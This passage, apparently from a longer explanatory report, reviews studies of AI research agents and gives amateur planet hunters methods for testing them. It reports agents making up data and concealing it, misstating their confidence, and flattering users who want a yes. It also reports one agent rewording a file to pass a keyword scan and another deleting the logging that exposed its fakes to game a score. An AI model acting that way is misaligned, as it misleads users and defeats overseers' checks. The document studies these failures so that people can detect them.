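*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when the data are missing, unlike in the supernova task. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received three tasks whose data files were empty or far too small. The correct response was to stop and report the problem. Each model tried each task three times with instructions that forbade it to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and three times with those rules left out.

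| | Failure reports forbidden | Failure reports allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Made up data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Made up data and hid it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Giving the agents permission to fail made them far more open about inventing data, but hardly affected whether they did it. The percentages are less precise than 63 runs would suggest, because those runs were only 21 combinations of model and task, each run three times, and most combinations gave the same decision every time. The paper's abstract can also suggest that every model always made up data, but the counts show that in some runs they did not.

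In one task, the data file contained nine column headings and no measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines it named. The script that generated the fake numbers looked like an ordinary step for preparing data. Anyone who recalculated the averages from the agent's own file would have got the same answers.

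In a different task, Qwen 3.5 had to call a remote service but had no access key. It made up the service's reply, including a plausible message number and usage statistics, and then analysed the reply as though the call had succeeded. In a planet search, the equivalent would be an agent that can't reach the data archive and makes up light curves to analyse instead.

Agents in other fields have done much the same. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of reproducing physics papers, some agents wrote faulty simulation code and then filled the output files with fixed values or rough approximations. The instructions had explicitly banned such values, but the files had the right format. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine the results of several published trials. It couldn't read some of the numbers because they were in images, so it reconstructed them from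 fragments and an assumed starting point. It then reported combined effects with p-values such as 0.047. These results looked precise because the formula for a p-value treats every input as a measurement, even a guess.

Partly missing data can be harder to notice than an empty file. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the tools of four agents and examined 2,100 runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15 percent of runs and usually reported the failure. When the tool returned only part of the data and no error message, that rose to 38 percent. One agent did correct arithmetic on real numbers but had received only half the rows, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

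Telling the agents never to make up values cut wrong or unsupported answers from 17 to 14 percent across all faults. It didn't help with partial data (the rate went from 38 to 40 percent), because an agent that hasn't detected a gap can't recognize that it is making up values. The four models were mostly small or old, but even the most reliable, DeepSeek-V4, gave wrong or unsupported answers in 27 percent of the partial-data runs.

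An incomplete download could hide a planet. Half of a light curve contains about half the transits, which lowers the detection score by a factor of √2. A planet that should score 9 sigma would then score about 6.4, below Kepler's threshold of 7.1. The agent would correctly report that it found nothing in the file, even though the star has a planet.

### Results that contradict the conclusion

Sometimes the agent has the evidence it needs and doesn't use it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying a molecule or working out the wiring of a hidden circuit. A language model labelled the steps in more than 600 records of these runs, marking where the agent gathered evidence or formed, tested or revised a hypothesis. Three experts checked 25 of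 the labelled records and agreed with about 96 percent of the labels.

In 68 percent of the records, the agent ignored some of the evidence it had gathered, and in 53 percent it made a claim it never tested. It revised a belief after a contradictory result in only 26 percent of the records.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and suspected a particular isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

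These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to drop a wrong conclusion when the evidence contradicts it. Agents ignored evidence most often (82 percent of records) in routine procedures, where they also performed best and where much of the output probably needs no response. They ignored it least often (60 percent) in tasks that required real investigation. The 26 percent figure for revision is a share of all records, and an agent whose first idea is right may never have a reason to revise it.

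In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Krishnan says that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The claim overstates the data, since the agents did revise in about a quarter of the records. The study also covered only three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind those of late 2026.

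*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong. In 68 of them, or 72 percent, evidence against the mistake appeared before its effects did. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued anyway in 19. In one of those 19, an agent asked to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A sample of failures leaves out the runs that agents rescued by acting on such evidence, so 7 in 68 is not a general rate. Still, the findings suggest that the reason for a wrong result is often in the agent's log, even if the closing summary omits it.

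An agent can also treat a contradiction in the data as part of the finding. In one of the tasks by Yang and colleagues, the speed of a flame should have fallen steadily as the pressure rose, but in the data it jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres per second. Kimi 2.5 detected the jump, split the data there and fitted a smooth curve nearly perfectly to the part without the anomaly. It then reported "two distinct combustion regimes" and offered four physical explanations, without suggesting a measurement error. Light curves contain many sudden jumps, most of which come from the spacecraft or the processing, and an agent could invent physical explanations for those too.

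Requiring an agent to record why its beliefs change may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that simply planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to new hypotheses or tests, without ever stating how the evidence had changed its beliefs. When a protocol required it to record each belief and the evidence behind each change, it did. Such a record makes the reasoning easier to check, though an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence it records.

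### Invented archives, papers and error bars

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate class at the University of Arizona. In the autumn of 2025, seven first-year students used language models to help with original research on galaxies. All seven finished a draft paper, but none of the drafts was ready to submit to a journal.

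The models returned false citations, links or summaries about 20 percent of the time. When one student asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about young stars in nearby galaxies, the model described a 2025 study of a star cluster with the James Webb Space Telescope and gave two links, but both led to a text on a different subject. Another model repeatedly named the wrong database and confidently wrote code to download data from archives that don't exist.

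A made-up archive should be one of the easier fabrications to catch, because the download fails as soon as someone runs the code. It becomes harder to catch when an agent gets this error and supplies the missing data itself, as Qwen 3.5 did.

Made-up error bars can make a poor measurement look like a detection without causing any obvious failure. When a student asked for the measurement uncertainties on the chemical make-up of gas clouds, the model often set them to 10 percent of the measured value instead of reporting that none had been published. Any value with a 10 percent error bar lies exactly 10 sigma from zero, however poor the data are. If the true uncertainty were 50 percent, the same value would be only 2 sigma from zero, which is too weak to count as a detection.

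Some mistakes took expertise to find. For one simulation of a star system, AI models combined numbers for the Milky Way's gravity from two papers, and the result was physically impossible. ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't diagnose the problem, so a student had to trace it. But in another project, ChatGPT detected from a plot that a simulated triple star was changing in an unphysical way, and correctly identified an equation in the code as the cause.

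These are the impressions of seven people, and the 20 percent is an estimate, not a count. The class used models ranging from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5.2, along with Claude and Gemini models of similar age, so its results describe those models. Agents' access to archives has clearly improved since. The amateur searches of 2026 depended on that access, and in Zhou (2026), *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, agents retrieved and read 45 of the 47 X-ray observations Zhou requested. The other two were still proprietary and encrypted, and the agents reported them as not measured.

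### Why software tests miss these errors

Agents usually test the code they write, and a report that "all tests passed" can make a wrong result look right. A software test runs code and checks the output against what the test's writer already knows or expects, so it can miss mistakes the writer didn't think of. If the same agent wrote both the code and the test, one misunderstanding can easily end up in both.

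Zhou measured how many defects automatic checks miss in tools written by AI agents. The agents use these tools to analyse data from IXPE, a space telescope that measures the polarization of X-rays. Before anyone reviews the code for a new tool, the checks run its tests twice, confirm that its output files exist and look for phrases that often accompany invented results. Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools, and the checks missed 47 of them.

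Nineteen of the defects produced wrong scientific results. Four of these errors, including an angle with the wrong sign and a confusion of degrees with radians, were each inserted twice, once in a tool that came with a test that exposed the error and once with a test that didn't. The checks caught all four errors when the test exposed them and missed the other 15 defects.

Checks on wording are even easier to get past. In one session, the automatic scan rejected a test file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text and resubmitted the file, which passed although it still generated made-up data. This was harmless in this case because the data were there to test the tool.

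(Code by humans has silent errors too. A trusted, human-written part of the same toolkit had been dropping the data from one of the telescope's three detectors until a person reported it.)

Comparing the results with published ones is a better test, but it can miss an error that shifts many numbers slightly. Zhou's pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole that pulls gas from a companion star, and all 14 agreed within 3 sigma. Yet all ten measurements related to the strength of the polarization were lower than the published values. If the ten were independent and unbiased, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries. They share the same data, so the actual probability is higher, but a related project traced the difference to how the analysis weighted individual X-rays. The pipeline had reported the pattern but had not found its cause.

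A correct calculation can still support a doubtful claim. In another analysis, Zhou's pipeline found a very strong correlation between polarization and the proportion of high-energy X-rays, with a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But two of the 24 points came from a source behind thick gas, which absorbs low-energy X-rays and so raises that proportion. The pipeline didn't detect the problem. The correlation also appeared within two individual sources, so it may well be real, but the p-value for all 24 points overstated the evidence for it. A software test wouldn't have caught this, because the program had calculated the correlation correctly.

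*Research with AI Agents* (2026) states that automatic verification works only if someone can specify the expected behaviour in advance. That is easy for a program that sorts a list. For a planet search, a person can add an artificial transit to the data and check whether the program finds it. This tests whether the code can detect planets, but it doesn't show that a planet caused a particular dip in the real data. Finding that out usually takes new observations, such as another transit at the predicted time or an image sharp enough to show which star is dimming.

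## Can the agent's own confidence, or a second model's review, be trusted?

People who can't check the astronomy themselves will probably judge an agent's findings by how sure it sounds and how it describes its work. They may also ask another model for its opinion. Each gives some information, but often much less than it seems to.

### How sure the agent says it is

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge their own work on real telescope data. It used 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, which photographs the northern sky and sends out an alert when something has changed. For each alert, the models received a new image, an older reference image of the same spot, the difference between the two, and 19 pieces of metadata, such as the object's brightness and the number of earlier detections.

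The task had three stages:

1. The model restated six of the metadata values.
2. It wrote down the key evidence, its leading interpretation and an alternative, and scored each of these from 0 to 5.
3. It classified the alert as a supernova, a variable star, an active galaxy (one whose centre flickers as matter falls into a giant black hole), an asteroid or an artefact.

The researchers tested eight models, five of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 runs. Every run made no mistakes in the first stage, so the later mistakes didn't come from misreading the metadata. The table shows the eight most accurate runs. Random guessing would score 20 percent.

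| Run | Correct, all classes (%) | Correct, active galaxies (%) | Average self-score (0 to 5) | Correlation of self-score with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 60.6 | 7.3 | 3.99 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 51.1 | 7.3 | 4.19 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 49.3 | 5.3 | 4.49 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 48.9 | 6.0 | 3.99 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 44.3 | 6.0 | 4.74 | 0.00 |
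| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 43.7 | 7.0 | 4.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 41.9 | 6.3 | 4.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 36.3 | 2.0 | 4.36 | 0.18 |

All the runs performed very poorly on active galaxies. The four most accurate runs each misclassified 91 to 93 percent of them as variable stars. A distant active galaxy can look like a single point, like a star, and images from one night don't show how its brightness changes over months. The metadata also left out the object's position on the sky, which would have helped because variable stars are concentrated towards the Milky Way.

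The answers counted as correct came from a separate program that astronomers already use to classify these alerts. It gave its active-galaxy labels a probability of 86 to 90 percent. If those probabilities are about right, some of the labels are wrong, but far too few to explain scores below 8 percent.

Five astronomers classified 15 of the alerts and matched the labels in 31 percent of their attempts. The best astronomer got 7 of the 15 right and Opus with reasoning got 8, which is weak evidence for the claim that models can beat experts at this task. The astronomers could also answer "don't know", and did so 8 times out of 75, while the models had to choose a class.

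Chen and colleagues call the match between self-scores and actual results "honesty". One of their three measures of it compared runs with one another. On average, a run that scored itself one point higher was about 31 percentage points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself the highest scores and was wrong more often than right.

The second check was whether the high scores in a run went to correct answers, which a user with a single model needs to know. Opus without reasoning did best on this check. It was right 53 percent of the time when its average score for an alert was 4 or more, and 39 percent of the time otherwise. With reasoning, Opus was more accurate overall, but its scores were useless for spotting errors. It was right 61 percent of the time when the score was high and 60 percent when it was low.

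These scores test calibration only indirectly, because the instructions asked the models to rate the quality of their written reasoning as well as their certainty about the class. Direct estimates have also been poor. The agents that searched simulated investment returns overestimated their chance of success, and in the tests on shuffled tables, a model's predictions of how well its analyses would hold up were barely related to the results.

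The researchers had the models re-examine 35 alerts from each of five runs, all of them alerts where the model had given its own answer a low score. The model saw its first answer but not whether it was right. Opus with reasoning corrected 10 answers and made no correct ones wrong, which raised its accuracy on these alerts from 51 to 80 percent. Opus without reasoning corrected 15 and also made no correct ones wrong. GPT-5.4 with reasoning corrected 6 but changed 3 of its 16 correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed no classifications but gave itself higher scores the second time.

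Asking Opus to look again seems worthwhile, though the evidence is limited. Opus gave low scores to almost 500 alerts in each mode, but the retries came from pools of only 109 and 121, so the 35 may not be typical. There was also no comparison group in which the model tried again without seeing its old answer.

### What the written account adds and leaves out

A model's written explanation can describe things that aren't in the data. Five astronomers graded the models' reasoning about one alert, a probable asteroid. The reference image showed nothing at its position, as expected for a moving object. Qwen3.5-35B wrote that the source was present in both images and brighter in the new one, and concluded that it was a variable star. It scored its own reasoning 4.5 out of 5, while the astronomers gave that reasoning 2.8. Across 12 runs on this alert, the models' scores for their own reasoning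 did not correlate with the astronomers' grades.

The alternative that a model rejects may be the most useful part of its explanation. A senior astronomer marked 44 percent of the text on alternatives as fully correct, compared with 23 percent of the text on leading interpretations. That may be partly because some models that chose the wrong class, including Qwen, named the right one as the alternative. This evidence comes from only one alert, but it is a good reason to ask an agent what else could explain a dip.

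Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Suppose an agent fails to download a star's light curve from another sector and doesn't mention it. A report that "no contradictory observations were found" would be literally true, because the agent never opened the data that could have contradicted its finding.

### A model that inspects someone else's fits

*Egent* (Ting, Saad and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to review measurements of dark lines in the spectra of stars. The strength of a line shows how much of an element the star contains. An ordinary program fits a curve to each line, and automatic checks send doubtful fits to the model, which looks at a plot. The model can accept the fit, change how the program does it, or flag the line as unreliable.

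The researchers compared the results with one expert's measurements of the same 18,615 lines. The typical difference was 5 to 7 milliångströms (mÅ), or about 11 to 12 percent of the average line strength. This agreement is respectable, but it is mostly due to the fitting program. When GPT-5-mini was the reviewer, it left the measurement unchanged in 71 percent of inspections.

A rule that rejected every fit with too much leftover scatter would have accepted 10,134 lines, with a typical difference from the expert of 5.4 mÅ. With the model's review, the system accepted 12,359 lines, with a typical difference of 5.8 mÅ. The review kept many measurements that the rule would have rejected, but it didn't make the accepted ones more accurate.

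The model was much worse at catching bad measurements, defined here as those that differed from the expert's by more than 10 mÅ. GPT-5-mini flagged only 11 percent of them and GPT-5 flagged 23 percent. (The paper's other percentages imply about 17 percent for GPT-5-mini, which is still low.) About 46 percent of the flagged lines were bad, compared with about 28 percent of the accepted ones, so a flag was a reason for more doubt, but the lack of one was little evidence that a measurement was good.

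Ting and colleagues point out that some of these differences come from legitimate choices about where to draw the baseline, so not every "bad" measurement is a mistake. But they also saw the model make some fits worse and miss others that were plainly bad.

### Scores that are close but rank the answers differently

Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues (2026), in *MAASAI*, compared a model's reviews with those of astronomers. Their system of agents answered 94 questions about radio astronomy from the scientific literature. GPT-5.5 scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including scientific correctness and support from the literature. Astronomers scored 59 of the answers on the same criteria.

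The average scores were nearly the same, at 3.56 from the model and 3.69 from the astronomers. Depending on the criterion, 73 to 89 percent of the model's scores were within one point of an astronomer's. But the model and the astronomers barely agreed on which answers were better. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Both results are possible because most of the scores were fairly high. If two people ignored the answers and picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, they would give the same score 33 percent of the time and come within one point 78 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 and the astronomers gave the same score in 27 to 39 percent of cases. So an AI reviewer can be "usually within one point of the experts" even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

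The astronomers didn't agree much with one another either, and on scientific correctness their agreement was no better than chance, so this doesn't show that the model was a worse judge than they were. The study was also small, and some of the questions had no settled answer. But someone with 50 planet candidates needs to know which ones to look at first, and a reviewer like this might rank them in a nearly arbitrary order.

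### Why several models can make the same mistake

A second opinion is useful to the extent that the reviewer approves real signals more often than false ones:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of real signals approved / share of false signals approved)

Suppose a shortlist contains 5 real planets and 45 false ones, and the reviewer approves 90 percent of the real ones. If it also approves 20 percent of the false ones, about a third of the signals it approves will be real. If it makes most of the same mistakes as the first agent and approves 80 percent of the false ones, only 11 percent will be real, compared with 10 percent before the review.

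When the four most accurate runs all answered "variable star", they were right at most 57 percent of the time, in a test with equal numbers of each class. Of the 300 active galaxies in the test, these runs called 274, 272, 276 and 278 variable stars. They gave only 100 other answers between them, so all four must have called at least 200 of the same galaxies variable stars. They can have agreed on that answer for at most 269 of the 300 real variable stars.

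Two of those runs used the same model, but the others used models from two different companies. Using another company's model doesn't remove the problem, because models are trained on much of the same text and may use the same public code. In this case they also had the same images and metadata gaps. Something similar probably happened in the test on the motions of stars, where models from three companies overestimated the same planets' signals by nearly the same amounts.

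When GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini inspected the same line in Egent, their final measurements typically differed by only 0.3 mÅ, while the system's measurements typically differed from the expert's by 5 to 7 mÅ. Ting and colleagues reasonably treat the close match between models as evidence that the choice of model matters little. But the 0.3 mÅ difference doesn't measure the size of the error, because both models were adjusting the same fitting program.

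A reviewer that sees only the first agent's report can catch contradictions in the text, but it can't detect a missing file that the report doesn't mention.

### When a second model helps

A second model is most useful when it points to a specific error that someone can check. In the search for distant objects, for example, a newer model found a bug in the orbit code. The team could fix the code and see what changed, so they didn't have to trust the model's general opinion of the work.

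Some of Egent's corrections were of this kind. At one nickel line, the model found two small dips that the fit had missed and gave their wavelengths. Adding them to the fit raised the measured strength from 9.0 to 11.5 mÅ, closer to the expert's 13.8 mÅ. A better fit alone would have been weaker evidence, because adding components nearly always improves a fit.

Models can also be good at comparing a text with clear criteria. *PseudoBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score 100 research reports on 14 points, such as whether a report kept to a given claim. Its agreement with a human scorer was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer can mostly tell from the text whether a report changes a claim, but it may lack the knowledge to tell whether an astronomical answer is correct. It therefore makes more sense to ask a second model whether the report mentions every failed step in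 the log than whether the planet is real.

### When the user wants a yes

The wording of a request can affect both the first agent and the reviewer. *PseudoBench* tested an extreme case, using 200 claims that its researchers considered outside serious scientific debate, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. The researchers told seven agent systems to carry out a research project supporting each claim and write a paper about it.

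The agents nearly always did so, in about 4 to 14 minutes on average. They openly refused at most 4 percent of the tasks. In another 1.5 to 13 percent, they wrote a report that rejected the claim or changed it beyond recognition.

The paper's headline figure is a best "resistance" score of 27.4 percent. Resistance is 100 minus the average of three scores, for the report's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness, so it is not a refusal rate. A report that refuted the claim but earned full marks for quality could score only about 67.

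In the main test, the researchers asked agents to support the claims, so the results measure whether agents refuse a bad request more than whether they believe the claims. When the researchers gave Codex a neutral request, the share of reports that rejected the claim rose from 7 to 48.5 percent. They count the other 51.5 percent as supporting pseudoscience, but that group includes reports that weakened the claim without dropping it completely.

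The agents stuck more closely to false claims that looked like ordinary science, about physics, engineering or the Earth, than to mystical claims or mathematical claims that they could check by calculation. A false planet detection is likely to be similarly hard for them to reject, because it comes with a light curve, a period and a plausible size.

Neutral wording doesn't solve everything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites Asher and colleagues (2026) among its evidence that language-model systems often p-hack (adjust an analysis until its result becomes significant) without a person directing them. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. The paper argues that traditional preregistration doesn't work well with language models, presumably because a person can quietly try several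 models and prompts before registering a plan. The alternative in its title is to register the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its calculations. According to Daniel Vaughan's *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each run the same open-ended statistical analysis 20 times to test whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy. Vaughan's *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that wording the request to favour a yes raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10 to 90 percent. The agents ran the same statistical analysis but left out the rule for deciding what counted as support and chose different results to report. The full table of estimates would have looked much the same either way, but a user who read only the verdict would have got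 an answer that depended mostly on the wording of the question.

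## How can an amateur measure an agent's error rate before believing it?

Amateurs who can't judge an agent's code can still test the whole search by running it on data where they already know the answer. Professional surveys measure their error rates this way. *NEMESIS* (Feliz, Maldonado Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) searched TESS images of 113,047 small red stars, then ran the same software on data with artificial planets added and on data with the order of the observations scrambled. The team let nobody add or remove candidates by eye, because these tests can't reproduce a person's judgement. An amateur search includes the agent's judgement, so the tests have to include the agent too, preferably without it being able to tell test data from real data.

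### Before the search

An amateur can hold back data from some of the sectors in which TESS observed the stars. The data are public, so an agent with internet access could download them anyway, and its download record is worth checking afterwards.

The choice of sectors matters because any error in the measured period adds up with every orbit. Suppose a planet orbits every three days and its transits last two hours. One sector contains about nine transits, which fix the period to within roughly 13 minutes. After 700 days, about the longest gap in the NEMESIS data, the predicted times could be off by two days, and almost any dip would count as a match. It is better to hold back a sector that comes soon after the searched ones, or to search enough sectors to fix the period more precisely.

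The next step is to write down what will count as a detection. Feliz and colleagues required a score above 6.2 and at least three transits. An amateur should also decide how many failed checks will rule out a candidate.

Keep a log of every analysis the agent tries, including the ones it abandons. Zhou's X-ray pipeline shows how such a count is used. It looked for a delay between two measures of polarization and found one with a p-value of 0.006, which was below its threshold of 0.01. But it had tested 12 stretches of data, and the chance of at least one result that strong among 12 is

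1 − (1 − 0.006)¹² ≈ 0.07

The pipeline therefore reported a candidate instead of a detection.

Finally, an amateur can tell the agent that "nothing found" is an acceptable answer. In the request for that search, Zhou called a null result "the expected, correct, and publishable outcome". This is worth doing but isn't enough, since the agents Yang and colleagues tested still made up data when allowed to report failure.

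### Start with known planets

The quickest test is to mix stars with known planets into the search and count how many of those planets the agent finds with the right period. The recovery rate is that count divided by the total number of known planets in the search, so Bond's 10 known planets don't give a rate without the total.

The result can mislead if the model learned the answer in training. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents analyse the well-known data on footballers' red cards. In early runs, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. A star's catalogue number could trigger similar recall, so the files need neutral names, no sky positions and shifted dates. Even then, a model might identify a famous planet from its orbital period.

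Known planets also tend to be easier to find than unknown ones, since they have already been found once. This bias may be small when the signals being compared are of similar strength. Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues (2025, *LEO-Vetter*) tested a program that sorts TESS signals and found that it kept 125 of 135 listed candidates (93 percent) and 91 percent of planted transits. Three confirmed planets failed with scores just under 10, but passed when the researchers used brightness measurements taken every two minutes. The choice of light curves, as well as the program, can therefore cause a planet to be missed.

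### Plant artificial transits

Planting a newly invented planet in the data avoids the memory problem because no model can have read about it. A simple program picks a star, a period, a starting time and a depth, then multiplies the star's brightness during each transit by (1 − depth).

An amateur should plant transits before the agent flattens the light curve, because flattening can remove a transit. Kepler's team planted signals even earlier, in the pixels of 190,128 targets, according to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), so their test also covered the step from images to light curves. An amateur who plants transits in finished light curves can't test that step.

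A separate agent session can write the program that plants the dips. An amateur can check that program without reading its code by planting a few 5 percent dips and looking at the plots. The dips should be obvious at the listed times, and a search that misses them is broken.

The searching agent must not have access to the list of planted signals or to the scoring program. Zhou cites a case in which researchers scored a self-modifying coding agent on how rarely it faked using a tool. The agent removed the logging that exposed the fakes and got a perfect score while continuing to fake.

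"Found" also needs a definition. NEMESIS counts a planted planet as found if two conditions hold:

- |found period − true period| / true period × (length of record / transit duration) ≤ 1
- the found transit time is within half a transit duration of a planted transit

The first condition means that the timing error, added up over the whole record, stays below one transit duration. The team first tried comparing the period error with the uncertainty that the search program reported. For one of their two search programs, the reported uncertainty was about 20 times too small, so this earlier rule rejected more than 1,800 correct answers. Under that rule, the program's measured recovery rate was 27 percent of the planets, compared with 41 percent under the final rule.

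Feliz and colleagues planted 19,728 transit signals, and their main search program recovered 8,209 of them. They give no overall recovery rate for the survey because it would depend on which planets they chose to plant. Planting mostly giant planets, for example, will inflate the rate. An amateur with 100 signals could plant 25 at each of four depths, spread over a range of periods, and report the recovery rate for each depth separately.

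Even a careful test tends to be somewhat easier than the real search. All the planted planets in NEMESIS crossed the middle of their stars, which gives the longest and deepest transits. The researchers also planted them only around stars with little light from neighbours, which excluded 65 percent of the survey's light curves.

### Search data that contain no planets

An amateur can count false alarms, which a planting test doesn't measure, by running the identical search on null data. There are several ways to make null data, and each preserves different kinds of noise.

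| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn each light curve upside down | Wave-like variation and noise that looks the same both ways up | Transits and eclipses, which become bumps | Flares become dips, and sudden drops become jumps |
| Cut the record into blocks and reorder them | Glitches and drifts within each block | Regular timing from one block to the next | A planet with a short period still repeats within a block |
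| Remove a candidate's dips, then shift each sector in time and reverse some of them | Most of that star's noise | The candidate, and timing that links sectors | Tests only one star |

Astronomers needed both inversion and shuffling for Kepler, because each method preserves a different kind of false signal. According to *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025), turning the data upside down preserves an electronic oscillation that produced many false signals with periods near 372 days. Shuffling preserves the sudden drops that cosmic rays cause in the detector, and these drops can line up by chance and look like transits. Thompson and colleagues shuffled the record in one-year blocks so that artefacts tied to the spacecraft's yearly cycle stayed at the same point in that cycle.

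Shuffling suits TESS better than inversion. Kunimoto and colleagues rejected inversion because sunlight scattered from the Earth and Moon, a major source of TESS false alarms, looks different upside down. Inversion also turned flares, which are common on small red stars, into many false dips. They instead swapped the two spacecraft orbits within each sector and then shuffled the sectors. Their search found 16,134 signals in the shuffled data and 18,424 in the real data, so most of the signals in the real data were probably false too.

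An amateur should first remove known planets and eclipsing binaries from the null data, because a few deep eclipses can line up with noise after shuffling and produce false alarms that wouldn't occur in the real search.

Identical treatment of the null data has to include the agent's choices. If the agent spent two weeks improving its program on the real data, running the finished program once on null data measures the program's false alarms but not the effect of those two weeks. A fuller test is to give a fresh agent the null data and the original request. This needn't cost much. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan searched about 17,000 stars in four agent sessions for a total of about $58.

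### An invented example

Suppose the agent finds 62 of 100 planted transits. The recovery rate is 62 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 52 to 72 percent.

The same search reports 20 signals in the real data and 12 in the upside-down data. If both contain the same amount of noise, about 12 of the 20 are probably false alarms. Purity is then (20 − 12) / 20, or 40 percent, although some of the other eight could be eclipsing binaries.

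That estimate is very uncertain. Even if all 20 signals were false, chance would produce a split of 20 to 12 or more in favour of the real data about 11 percent of the time. More null runs would help, but they have to come from shuffling, because there is only one way to turn a light curve upside down. If ten different shuffles gave an average of 12 signals, the probability would fall to about 3 percent.

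The null data may also contain too few false alarms. A better estimate uses the signals that the agent detected at first but then rejected:

expected false alarms = signals rejected in real data × (null signals accepted / null signals rejected)

Suppose the agent detected 500 signals in the real data and rejected 480, leaving 20, and detected 300 in the upside-down data and rejected 288, leaving 12. The expected number of false alarms in the real data is 480 × 12/288 = 20, so all the signals on the final list could be noise. This calculation uses the number of rejected signals, which is a good reason to keep them in the log.

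### Why a published error rate doesn't carry over

NEMESIS gives a real result close to the invented one. Its final list had 558 detections, and the shuffled data implied that 329 were false alarms, so about 41 percent were something other than noise. That percentage differed greatly between weak and strong signals.

| Score | Detections | Expected false alarms | Share that are not false alarms |
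|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 408 | 315 | 23% |
| 8 or higher | 150 | 14 | 91% |

The team also ran TRICERATOPS, the program that Tripp's agent used, and it favoured a planet for 232 candidates around stars with no listed planet or candidate. But TRICERATOPS can't rule out false alarms, and 207 of the 232 scored below 8. If the shares in the table apply to them, only about 70 of the 232 are more than noise.

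Feliz and colleagues used Kunimoto's sorting program with small changes. In Kunimoto's test, only 14 of 15,655 shuffled signals passed, which implied that the resulting list was 97 percent free of false alarms. That test required a score above 9 and used longer records for many of the stars. Kunimoto's team also tuned the program on the same shuffled signals they used to test it, which probably made the result look a little better. A respected tool's published error rate therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent that uses the tool.

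Null runs for a single star give weaker evidence than they may seem to. Tripp's candidate scored 13.4, and none of 100 shuffled versions of the star's light curve scored above 11.85. With no false alarms in n runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs this is 3 percent. At that rate, a search of 10,000 similar stars could still produce 300 false alarms.

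### Open the sectors set aside

Once the candidate list is final, an amateur can test it on the held-out sectors. The agent should write down when each candidate's next dips are due before it opens those files. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan fitted the timing of one candidate to two sectors and predicted dips in two later ones. Comparing the match with 400 null runs of the whole procedure gave a p-value of about 0.002, close to the smallest that 400 runs can establish. A separate agent that could read the work but not change it found a 1,000-day error in the starting time, which could easily have ruined the test.

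Held-out data can properly test a prediction only once. If the prediction fails and the agent adjusts the period to fit the held-out sector, that sector has become part of the search.

Among many candidates, some will match by luck. Feliz and colleagues measured how often this happens by randomly reassigning their detections to different stars. The shuffled lists contained 3.65 matching pairs on average, compared with 48 in the real list. So nearly all the repeated signals did not match by luck, whatever caused them.

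### Run the agent again from the start

A single run gives one of many results the same agent could have produced. Bertran and colleagues measured how far those results can differ. They gave four models three data sets, each with a fixed question: the red-card question, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and one about television news and political views. The agents chose how to clean and analyse the data.

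Another model read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as made-up results. Among the runs that passed, the estimated effect of television news still ranged from negative to positive. The estimates differed because of ordinary choices, such as which other factors to adjust for and which years to combine.

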